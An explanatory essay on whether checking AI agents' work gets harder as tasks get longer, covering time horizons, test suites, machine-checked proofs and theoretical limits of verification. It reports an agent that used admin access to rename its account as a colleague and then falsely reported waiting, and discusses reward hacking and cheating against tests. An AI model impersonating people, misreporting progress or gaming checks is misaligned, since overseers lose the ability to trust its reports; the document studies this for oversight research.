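# Does checking AI agents' work get harder or easier as their tasks get longer?

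## What it means to verify agent work, and what makes a task long

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. To verify an agent's work is to decide whether it is acceptable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best agents could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. Researchers disagree about whether checking agents' work gets harder or easier as tasks get longer, partly because they mean different things by "checking" and "longer".

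Suppose a company has an agent rewrite its billing system, a job that would take a good engineer three working weeks, or 120 hours. The agent delivers the new program and reports that everything works. To decide whether to switch off the old system, an engineer at the company needs to know three things. The first is whether the new system produces correct invoices. The second is whether it is the system the company wanted. The agent worked from a specification, a written statement of what the work must achieve, which may not have mentioned that two old customers pay quarterly because everyone in the finance office knows it. The third is whether the agent broke anything else. For example, it might have loosened the permissions on the customer database to complete a data transfer and never restored them, and the new program would still pass every test. A change like this, which the agent makes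 outside the product itself, is called a side effect.

Good work can also fail a check because the specification is faulty. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a run in which the agent found a better solution for the user but failed the evaluation as written.

The new program is the artifact, which is whatever the work leaves behind for people to use or inspect. In other jobs, the artifact might be a proof or a report. The trajectory is the record of everything the agent did and saw along the way. Anthropic calls this the "transcript" and includes the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. A verifier is anything that decides whether the work is acceptable, such as the engineer, a test suite, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or a second language model, called an AI judge.

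An outcome check examines only the artifact. The engineer can run last year's orders through the new system and compare its invoices with the old ones, without examining how the agent wrote the code. A process check examines the trajectory. OpenAI offers developers a tool that does this by running a grader over the trace of a run. It contrasts this tool with "black-box" evaluation, which gives less insight into why an agent succeeds or fails.

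Outcome checks are good evidence about the invoices but poor evidence about the database permissions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed agent runs, formalises this distinction. It defines a task specification as a condition on the final state, invariants that must hold wherever they apply, a set of authorised actions, and a budget. The agent completes the task if the final state meets its condition. It does so in compliance with policy only if every action was also authorised and the invariants held. A verifier can check completion from the final state, but checking compliance requires examining the whole run, because an unauthorised step may leave no trace in the final state. For example, an agent could read customers' card numbers without authorisation and leave the billing system unchanged.

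### What "long" can mean

Unless stated otherwise, task length means the hours a skilled person would need. The billing job is long because it would take a person three weeks, even though the agent may finish it overnight.

Other measures count what happened in a particular run. These include steps (the turns in which the agent acts), tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), elapsed hours, and changes to outside systems, such as messages, payments and edits to a live database. In their dependability study, Wang and colleagues add the number of agents and the number of sessions.

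These measures can diverge widely. In one run that the study describes in detail, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent used its administrator login to the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question to a different colleague, addressed the message to Alex, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the false name.

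Only two of the 98 actions in that run, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and those two are what matter. An outcome check would correctly show that no server is running, but the account would stay renamed. A reviewer reading the trajectory would have to go through all 98 actions to find those two.

Larger runs show the same mismatch. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens even though each decision is simple. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, instead sets a time limit of up to eight hours.

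The right measure of a task's length depends on how the reviewer checks the work. If she reads the trajectory, her effort grows with the number of tokens. If she looks for damage, it grows with the number of outside changes the agent made, provided that she has a reliable list of them. Wang and colleagues point out that agent frameworks often keep no record of which changes have already taken effect. If she checks only the outcome, her effort depends instead on the artifact and on whether a good test for it exists.

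A step count also goes up when an agent does badly. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, so the dependability study distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number an agent takes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called HORIZON based on much the same distinction. Its "intrinsic horizon" is the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need to complete the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, from the search to the checkout, however many attempts an agent needs.

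The definition is clear but hard to apply to large jobs. The HORIZON team would get the minimum number of steps from expert demonstrations, solvers that compute the best route, or formal specifications. That works for a web purchase, but nobody knows the shortest route for a billing system. The same number of steps also means different things in different fields. An agent controlling a robot may reliably move a single coloured cube but fail completely once the task needs three steps in a row, while web agents can cope with that many. And although a benchmark designer can ignore wasted steps, a reviewer reading the trajectory has to read the failed attempts too, because one of them may have left changes behind.

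### How METR measures a time horizon

Human time avoids these problems because it does not depend on the agent's run. The best-known measure of agents' progress, the time horizon, is based on it. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

To measure how long tasks are, METR pays skilled professionals to do them and times the attempts. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the original study they ranged from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest was to pick the shell script out of four file names (three seconds). Longer ones were to write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) and to speed up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics processors (eight hours). A later version of the suite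 has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data for that version and reports about four human attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For the 29% of tasks with no valid measurement, it uses an expert's estimate.

The agent then attempts every task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the agent's successes against the logarithm of task length. With *h* for the length of the task in human hours, the curve amounts to

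*p*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + (*h*/*T*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *β* sets how steeply success falls off, and *T* is the time horizon. When *h* equals *T* the bracketed fraction is 1 and the chance of success is one half, so *T* is the 50% reading. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 0.8. If *β* were exactly 1 it would be a quarter of *T*. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than *T*, which puts *β* a little below 1.

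The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, as the FAQ on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

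A model's time horizon is a single number, but it is quite uncertain. METR (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it would hardly change the trend over time. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. In May 2026, METR still warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

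A task's length also depends on who does it. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. If the same ratio held for the billing system, a job that takes a newcomer 120 hours would take its old maintainer about 7 to 24 hours. METR's horizons are measured in the newcomer's time. A reviewer may be a newcomer or a maintainer, and one who does not know the system has to learn it before she can judge the work.

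METR's choice of tasks limits what its time horizon can show about checking. Its tasks are coherent units that can't be trivially split up, so METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The HORIZON benchmark counts differently, since one of its two ways of lengthening a task is to string independent tasks together and add up their steps, plus an extra amount for switching between them. A reviewer can divide the checking of a thousand separate problems among colleagues, but can't easily do that with one tangled debugging task.

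More important, a program can score every task in the suite. The horizon therefore measures the length of tasks agents can finish where an easy way to check the outcome already exists. It does not estimate how much effort checking takes where no such check exists. METR (2026) adds that AI developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so it is hard to build gradable tasks that do not overstate performance in real work.

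Even then, METR does not rely on the scoring program alone. Its staff look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check without doing what the check's designers wanted. They search the runs with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones. The thousand or so runs of an evaluation should in theory take about a day, but the whole procedure, including setup, fixing broken tasks and review, takes at least one to two weeks.

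### Three questions about cost and error

*V*(*h*) is the number of hours it takes to check a task of length *h* to some agreed standard, and *G*(*h*) is the number of hours it takes to do the task. If a person does the work, *G* is *h*. If an agent does it, *G* is the cost of running the agent, converted into hours of an engineer's pay. "Does checking get harder?" may be a question about *V*, about the ratio *V*/*G*, or about how many mistakes a verifier makes when its budget stays the same, and these questions can have different answers.

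In an invented but plausible example, an engineer needs 2 hours to check a one-day job of 8 hours, and 12 hours to check the three-week billing system. If people do both jobs, *V*/*G* falls from 25% to 10%, even though checking takes six times as long. The ratio falls while checking time rises whenever *V* grows with task length but more slowly than *G* does. If *V* is proportional to a power of *h*, the exponent in this example is about 0.66, so each doubling of task length adds 58% to checking time and reduces *V*/*G* by about a fifth.

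A company will notice one figure or the other depending on how it uses longer tasks. Suppose it has 1,200 hours of work to hand out. Split into 150 one-day jobs, the work needs 300 hours of checking. Split into ten three-week jobs, it needs only 120. But if a company goes from handing out ten one-day jobs a week to ten three-week jobs a week, its weekly checking rises from 20 hours to 120, and it needs three full-time reviewers instead of half of one. People who expect checking to remain a small amount of work tend to imagine the total work staying fixed, while those who worry about it tend to imagine the number of jobs staying fixed.

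The ratio also changes if the work becomes cheaper to do while checking stays the same. Suppose the agent costs a twentieth as much as the engineer. The work on the billing system then costs the equivalent of 6 engineer-hours and checking it still takes 12, so *V*/*G* is 2. For the one-day job, *V*/*G* is 5. The ratio still falls as tasks get longer, but in both cases the company spends more on checking the work than on having it done.

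When checking time does not grow with the job, the error rate can rise. Suppose the reviewer gets 2 hours for any job, and the billing system contains one serious defect, which is equally likely to be anywhere and which she will spot if she looks at the right part. In 2 hours she covers a sixth of what a full check would cover, so she misses the defect five times out of six. Her false acceptance rate, the share of bad work that she accepts, is 83%. On the one-day job, with the same 2 hours and the same skill, it would be zero. A figure for *V* therefore means little without the error rate, because a reviewer can always spend less time checking by accepting more bad work.

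Even if a verifier's error rate stays the same, a larger share of the work it accepts will be bad as tasks approach the limit of what the agent can do. If a verifier accepts all good work and 20% of bad work, about one in 21 accepted jobs is bad on tasks where the agent succeeds 80% of the time. At the agent's 50% horizon, where it succeeds half the time, one in six accepted jobs is bad.

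## The view that long tasks stay cheap to check

Some answers take a very long time to find and almost no time to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but anyone with a proposed answer can multiply the two numbers and compare the result with the product in a split second. The check is one multiplication, however long the search took. People who expect agents' long tasks to stay quick to check think that much of agents' work is like this.

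In computer science, a yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, there must be a checking program *C* and a polynomial *p* such that, for any input of length *n*, the answer is "yes" exactly when *C* accepts the input together with some certificate at most *p*(*n*) symbols long. *C* must also finish within *p*(*n*) steps. The definition limits the time needed to check a certificate but puts no comparable limit on the time needed to find one.

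*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But to check a proposed list of 300 names, a computer only has to look up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs.

The guarantee covers only "yes" answers. Nobody knows of a short certificate that would always prove that Facebook contains no such group. A report that a program has no security holes is also a claim that something does not exist. Most computer scientists believe that solutions to some NP problems are harder to find than to check, but this question, known as P versus NP, was still open in December 2026.

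### From puzzles to ordinary work

Jan Leike, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, applied the idea to ordinary work in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted AI systems to take over much of the research on making AI safe while people evaluated the results. That plan depends on evaluation taking much less effort than the research itself. Leike called this "a very general principle that holds across many domains". Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. If those judgements were no better than chance, Leike argues, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

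His most quantitative example is academic review. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend about three hours each on it, which puts *V*/*G* at about 1.2%. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. That is not far above the 62.5% expected by chance if each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, which is roughly the conference's usual rate. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, for instance because neither re-ran the experiments.

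The NeurIPS figures show that *V* can be far below *G*, but not that *V*/*G* falls as tasks get longer. A page limit like the one on conference papers could make it fall, because reviewers have about the same amount to read whether the research took three months or two years. However, they never see most of the work.

Leike gives exceptions too. Writing your signature is easier than deciding whether a given squiggle is your signature. Work that someone has designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. He also suggests that when a reviewer cannot safely run a program, rewriting it might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In a talk the next year, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike said that people would struggle to evaluate a whole codebase reliably because it might contain many subtle bugs. Confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is much easier, so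 he proposed having a second AI model look for bugs. His optimism about large software projects therefore depends on AI help with the checking.

Another AI researcher, Jason Wei, used the same asymmetry to predict what AI will learn to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) he lists five properties that make a task easy to check:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
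2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

His "verifier's law" is that the more a task has these properties, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". The reason is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, gets a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model learns more when scores are quick and reliable. In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar prediction and adds that the model must be able to restart the task and make many attempts.

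If Wei and Karpathy are right, developers can train agents directly on three-week jobs only when they have a way to score them. The long tasks that agents master first should then be ones that take little effort to check. But this only predicts which tasks agents will do well, and companies will also give them long jobs that nobody knows how to score.

Not all of Wei's examples suggest that long tasks stay quick to check. He says a team of engineers needs many years to write a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that photos upload but can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and the same would be true of longer numbers. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and each extra paragraph adds more claims to check.

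### Why checking time might not grow

The claim about length is clearest when the specification sets the check before the work starts. *V* is then a constant, *v*. If a person does the work, *V*/*G* is *v*/*h*, so doubling the length of the task halves the ratio.

Suppose the company with the billing system already has a program that runs last year's orders through the old and new versions and lists every invoice that differs. An engineer needs 2 hours to run it and review the list, however much of the system has changed. For the 120-hour rewrite, *V*/*G* then falls from 10% to 1.7%. If an agent does the work at a twentieth of the cost, the ratio falls from 2 to one third, and checking costs less than the work on any job longer than 40 hours.

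How plausible this view is depends on why the task is long. Factoring a large number takes a long time because the answer is hard to find, but the answer stays short and quick to check however long the search lasts. Other tasks take a long time because there is a lot to build. A bigger program needs more tests, so a person's checking time doesn't grow only if a machine can run the extra tests and something other than a person can supply the correct results to compare against. In 2026, there were impressive examples of both kinds of task that took people little time to check.

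### Machine-checked proofs

In his 2022 essay, Leike imagined an AI system that takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof or a counterexample, which a proof checker could verify. By 2026, AI models were producing proofs of this kind for major open problems.

One of these problems was about how hard it is to find answers that are easy to check. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem in NP whose input is a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables. Each condition requires at least one of three things to hold (for example, "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true"), and the question is whether some assignment of true and false meets them all. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, was that finding one that meets all the conditions takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* greater than zero.

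In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation, and Anthropic followed with its own. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^*E* steps, up to a polynomial factor, where *E* is at most a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). For any fixed *c* > 0, *E* is smaller than *cn* once *n* is large enough, so the hypothesis is false.

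OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. To write such a proof, a person or an AI model first defines every concept the theorem needs. Here those are a formula, a satisfying assignment, the machine that runs the algorithm and the way to count its steps. Each definition uses only earlier ones and a few basic notions in Lean's logic. The person or model then states the theorem in these terms and proves it, usually with a script of short commands such as "split into cases" or "use induction".

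Lean expands the script into a full proof that spells out every inference, including those a mathematician would skip. A small program called the kernel then tests each inference against a fixed set of logical rules. If a step derives *B* from *A* and "*A* implies *B*", the kernel checks that the proof has established both and that the *A* in one matches the *A* in the other. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Lean can also list the axioms the proof relies on, which are statements accepted without proof. The list exposes any gap that the author has filled with an assumption.

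A reader who trusts the kernel does not have to follow the proof, even if it is clumsy or a million lines long. But the kernel cannot check whether the theorem means what its readers think it means. For example, if the definition of running time counted an entire exhaustive search as one step, it would be trivial to prove that 3-SAT has a "fast" algorithm. A person therefore has to read the theorem's statement, every definition it depends on, and the list of axioms, but can skip definitions and intermediate results that appear only inside the proof.

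Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) says the main risk is that Lean could verify a different theorem from the one people intended, not that Lean has bugs. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) says reviewers of the refutation must establish that the formal statement describes ordinary 3-SAT, that the definitions of the machine and its running time express the claimed bound, and that the proof does not rest on problematic assumptions.

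Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, published a check of the formal statement, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), the day after OpenAI's announcement. Szeider did not assess whether the proof was correct, but found that the Lean statement expressed the intended result with a weaker bound than the printed paper. The exponent in the Lean version contains the square of log log *n*, where the printed paper has log log *n*. Either bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the Lean proof does not cover the paper's sharper one.

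Szeider also calculated that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory. The proof is still correct, but it would be useless to a company that had ordered a faster program for 3-SAT.

How much a person must read does not depend on how much work went into the proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents found the result and that Lean has checked it. Scientific American wrote that this certification "all but guarantees its correctness". A mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true can read its statement and definitions without studying what the agents did. Lean takes longer to check longer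 proofs, but computer time is cheap.

Writing a proof in Lean can take a lot of work. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) discusses a theorem whose proof on paper comes down to a single formula. One step is to show that a computer can combine some simple operations on strings of bits in polynomial time. This is so obvious that an earlier post on the same theorem did not mention it, yet it is "just very complicated to formalize in Lean". The post was meant to explain why some of OpenAI's October results had no Lean proof, but before the post appeared, OpenAI released a Lean proof of the result it gave as an example.

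Writing the proof counts towards *G*, the effort of doing the task, and not towards *V*, the effort of checking it. A proof checker shifts work from the reader to the writer, and agents have made the writer's work much easier. This is a strong reason to expect checking to stay easy wherever agents can deliver a proof with their work.

### MirrorCode

Large programs rarely come with a proof of correctness, but a good set of tests can do a similar job. MirrorCode is a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. METR announced it in April 2026 in Rein's *MirrorCode*, subtitled "Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks".

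In each task, the agent has to rebuild a command-line program without seeing its source code. It can run the original with any input and observe the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, compression tools and interpreters for programming languages.

Whatever the original program outputs counts as the right answer, so the designers could prepare hundreds or thousands of tests for each program without working out the answers by hand. According to Epoch AI, they drew on the original programs' own test suites, real-world data and tests written with help from language models. The new program passes a test only if its output matches the original's exactly, and the task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test.

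An agent could cheat by storing a table of the right answers, so the designers keep some of the tests hidden, 34% on average. It could also write a program that calls the original, so they run the tests in a separate environment that doesn't contain it. When they instructed agents to cheat, none succeeded.

The best-known result concerns gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an edge case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Strictly, they did not solve the task, but Epoch considers them near-perfect. So a person still had to judge how much the failed test mattered.

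If that decision took an hour, *V*/*G* would be between 0.15% and 1.25%, based on the estimated human time and a 40-hour week. But reading a 16,000-line program at 400 lines an hour would take a reviewer 40 hours. If her time costs $100 an hour, the review would cost $4,000, about 16 times what the agent cost.

The same kind of test works for longer runs. On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. The tests identify failures as easily as successes. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that when Epoch released the full benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar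 utility.

Epoch warns that the models have probably seen the original source code during training, since the targets are open-source programs. It screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation probably does not explain most of the results, though Epoch cannot rule out that it helped. This possibility affects what the results show about agents' ability, but not what the tests cost to run.

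MirrorCode tasks are also unusual, which matters more for how hard the work is to check. Epoch says that the original program, its documentation and the example tests form "a precise specification". Few jobs come with such a specification. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone replying on METR's behalf said that MirrorCode had turned out to be less representative of the tasks in METR's existing suite. Even if the code passes every test, other engineers may not be able to use and maintain it.

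### Writing the specification once

The main objection to both examples is that someone had already defined success. Researchers had formally stated the Exponential Time Hypothesis 27 years before it was refuted, and gotree was already a working program. Most long tasks start with neither a formal statement nor a finished product to copy.

The billing system falls in between. The company can compare the new system's invoices with the old one's. If the old system bills the two old customers quarterly, the comparison will show that the new one is billing them monthly by mistake. But if someone in the finance office has always corrected those invoices by hand, both systems will produce the same wrong invoices, and the comparison will miss the error. The old system also can't be used to check anything the company wants the new one to do differently.

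People who expect checking to stay easy can reply that a specification is worth the effort of writing because it can be reused. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, such as preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. MirrorCode reuses its tests across programming languages. Agents can rebuild each of its 22 published target programs in any of six languages, which makes 132 tasks, and the same tests work for all six because they compare only outputs. Likewise, once mathematicians have agreed on a good Lean definition of running time, they can use it in later theorems without examining it again.

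Some software companies have begun to share specifications instead of programs. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison describes a StrongDM release that contains no code, only three documents that specify the software in great detail, with instructions to give them to a coding agent. Many people can reuse those documents, but each still has to check that their own agent's program meets the specification.

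How much reuse saves depends on how many jobs share the specification. Suppose it takes *S* hours to write the specification and its tests, *k* jobs use them, and each job needs *u* hours of updates to the tests and *r* hours to run them and study the results. The cost of checking one job is then

*V* = *S*/*k* + *u* + *r*

If the billing company spends 60 hours writing tests, uses them for one rewrite without updating them, and spends 2 hours reviewing the results, *V* is 62 hours, more than half the 120 hours the job takes. If 20 such jobs share the tests and each needs 3 hours of updates, *V* falls to 8 hours per job, or about 7% of the job. *V* never falls below 5 hours, however many jobs share the tests, because each job still needs 3 hours of updates and 2 hours of review.

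The reply therefore works well for jobs that companies do repeatedly, such as moving programs to a new language or upgrading a system whose behaviour should stay the same. It is much weaker for a long project that nobody will repeat, because *k* is 1 and *S* tends to grow with the project, since someone has to decide what counts as right for each thing the product must do. If *S* is always half of *h*, then *V*/*G* never falls below 50%, however long the task is. Writing a complete formal specification can take as much work as writing the program.

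Reusing tests can also repeat a mistake. Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, notes that tests check only what someone chose to check, and doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. If the author of the billing tests forgets the quarterly customers, none of the 20 jobs that use the tests will be checked for those customers. Hidden tests also lose their value if they leak into models' training data. Epoch keeps three of MirrorCode's targets private.

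Leike's recent experience suggests how hard it can be to write a specification for research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that Anthropic made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though its research on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI work that people could not reliably judge unaided) focused on them for much of 2025. He is more hopeful about areas of alignment research where researchers have found ways to measure progress. For some of the others, he suggests writing a detailed scoring guide, letting AI systems optimise their work against it, and refining the guide until it is hard to cheat. With that method, the check is no longer fixed before the work starts, and people have to study what the agents produce to improve the guide.

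## The view that checking gets harder as tasks get longer

People who expect checking to get harder accept that some answers are easy to check, but think those answers are a poor guide to the rest. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. He says that anyone who studies mainly those problems will conclude that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one, though they have learned this only about problems whose solutions are easy to check.

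### One design that works, many ways to fail

Wentworth's example concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts. If a program *H* could, a programmer could write a second program, *D*, that runs *H* on *D*'s code and then does the opposite of what *H* predicts, so *H* would be wrong about *D*. Running a program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day.

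The writer's job is easier because she needs only one program and can choose one she understands, while the checker has to handle any program he is given. In security, likewise, an engineer who builds a login page needs only one design that keeps intruders out and can copy a well-known one, but a reviewer who certifies somebody else's page has to rule out every way in, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

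One commenter on the post suggests a neater example. Anyone can multiply two large primes to get a number with exactly two prime factors, but a checker who sees only the product has to factor it to confirm this. Cook used the same multiplication to show how easy checking can be, but in that example the checker also received the two primes. The difficulty of checking therefore depends heavily on whether the maker supplies evidence with the work. Another commenter argues that the halting example overlooks this, because someone who claims that a program halts should supply a proof, and the checker can send back any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

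The checker can also refuse borderline work. If the job is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a pile of 6.0000001 inches is very hard to judge, but she can ask for a taller one. This works well against honest mistakes but less well against a maker who wants bad work to pass. She sends back only work she doubts, so such a maker looks for bad work that she will feel sure is good.

A defender of the post argues that everyday checking looks easy only because nobody expects it to catch everything. If missing an error in a paper meant a death sentence, the defender says, almost nobody would agree to review papers. The reply was that nobody would agree to write them either, and that a reasonable chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation worthwhile. The two sides disagree less about *V*, the hours that checking takes, than about what false acceptance rate is tolerable.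 A reasonable chance may be enough when the error is a wrongly formatted invoice, but not when it is a security hole that exposes every customer's card number.

The most important reply for AI oversight is Leike's point that a reviewer can easily confirm a flaw once a second AI model has found it. A commenter made the same argument after looking at results from the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

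Having a second model look for flaws makes them easier to find, but it doesn't show that none are left. Suppose the second model reports ten flaws, the agent fixes them, and the model then reports nothing. The reviewer still has to decide how much to trust that last result, and she can't check it the way she checked the ten reports. Its reliability depends on how thoroughly the model searched, and a larger product has more places to search.

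In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the argument from programs to shopping. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find flaws he would have paid to fix. He did not notice them when he bought it because he did not know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to do better. He expects work that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way.

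Commenters object that this changes the claim, because the shopper may find it hard to judge a refrigerator but would find it far harder to build one. Wentworth's household examples suggest that *V* is large, while the optimists mostly argue that it is small compared with *G*, the effort of doing the work. Both can be true, but this is less likely once agents have greatly reduced *G*.

### Verifiers as stand-ins for what people want

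Whether a program halts is a precise question, but for most work somebody first has to decide what to ask. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team, which develops AI models at the Chinese company Alibaba, builds on this difficulty to argue that a verifier never directly measures what people want. A test suite, a scoring guide or a model trained to predict human ratings instead measures a proxy, something that usually goes along with what people want.

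The proxy is incomplete from the start because people often cannot state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. Nobody at the billing company would think to write "do not send two invoices for the same order" until a customer received two.

Training makes the mismatch worse, because a model learns to do whatever passes the check, including things the developers didn't intend to reward. The Qwen team therefore regards reward hacking as an inevitable result of optimising hard against an imperfect measure. A check can also stop being useful when every attempt passes, because the scores no longer separate good work from bad. In either case, developers have to improve the verifier, and they have to do so again once the model learns to exploit the new version or pass it every time. The "horizon" in the title refers to this target, which keeps moving as the model improves.

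Some of the same pressure exists after training. In long coding jobs, according to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the agent usually writes code, runs the tests it can see, and revises until they pass. The paper argues that once agents write more code than developers can review, oversight "collapses onto a single surface", the test suite. A longer job gives the agent more rounds of revision against the same tests.

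*The Verification Horizon* sets three demands for a good verifier:

1. Scalability: it is cheap enough to use on the huge number of attempts that training requires.
2. Faithfulness: it reflects most of what the user really wants, and not some narrow substitute.
3. Robustness: its judgements stay accurate on varied and adversarial work, even as the model that produces the work gets better.

The team argues that most existing verifiers meet only two of these criteria. Unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of a program, cost little to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. An AI judge also costs little to run and can consider much more, including whether code is readable or a page is pleasant to use, but a stronger model may learn to exploit its weaknesses. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

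This is a useful way to sort verifiers, but it doesn't always hold. MirrorCode's tests nearly meet all three demands, because the original program's behaviour is almost all that anyone wants from those tasks. Robustness also matters most to developers who use a verifier to train a model. A company that checks one finished product isn't training a model to pass its check, although the model it uses may have learned to pass similar ones.

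The Qwen team expects intent to be "at its most open" on long tasks. A specification for a complete program usually describes what the program should do and how other software connects to it, and leaves the internal design to the agent. A full test suite could easily need hundreds of cases. Different designs also fail in different places, so someone who writes tests before seeing the code may miss the odd cases that a particular design creates. The team argues for this but does not measure how the mismatch changes with task length.

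### Rice's theorem

In a footnote, *The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, as independent support. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof shows that any such method would solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program produces correct invoices. For any program *P*, we can write a program *Q* that runs *P* and then, if *P* halts, runs a billing program known to be correct. *Q* produces correct invoices exactly when *P* halts, so applying the checker to *Q* would tell us whether *P* halts, which Turing proved impossible in general. The same construction works for other properties, with small changes.

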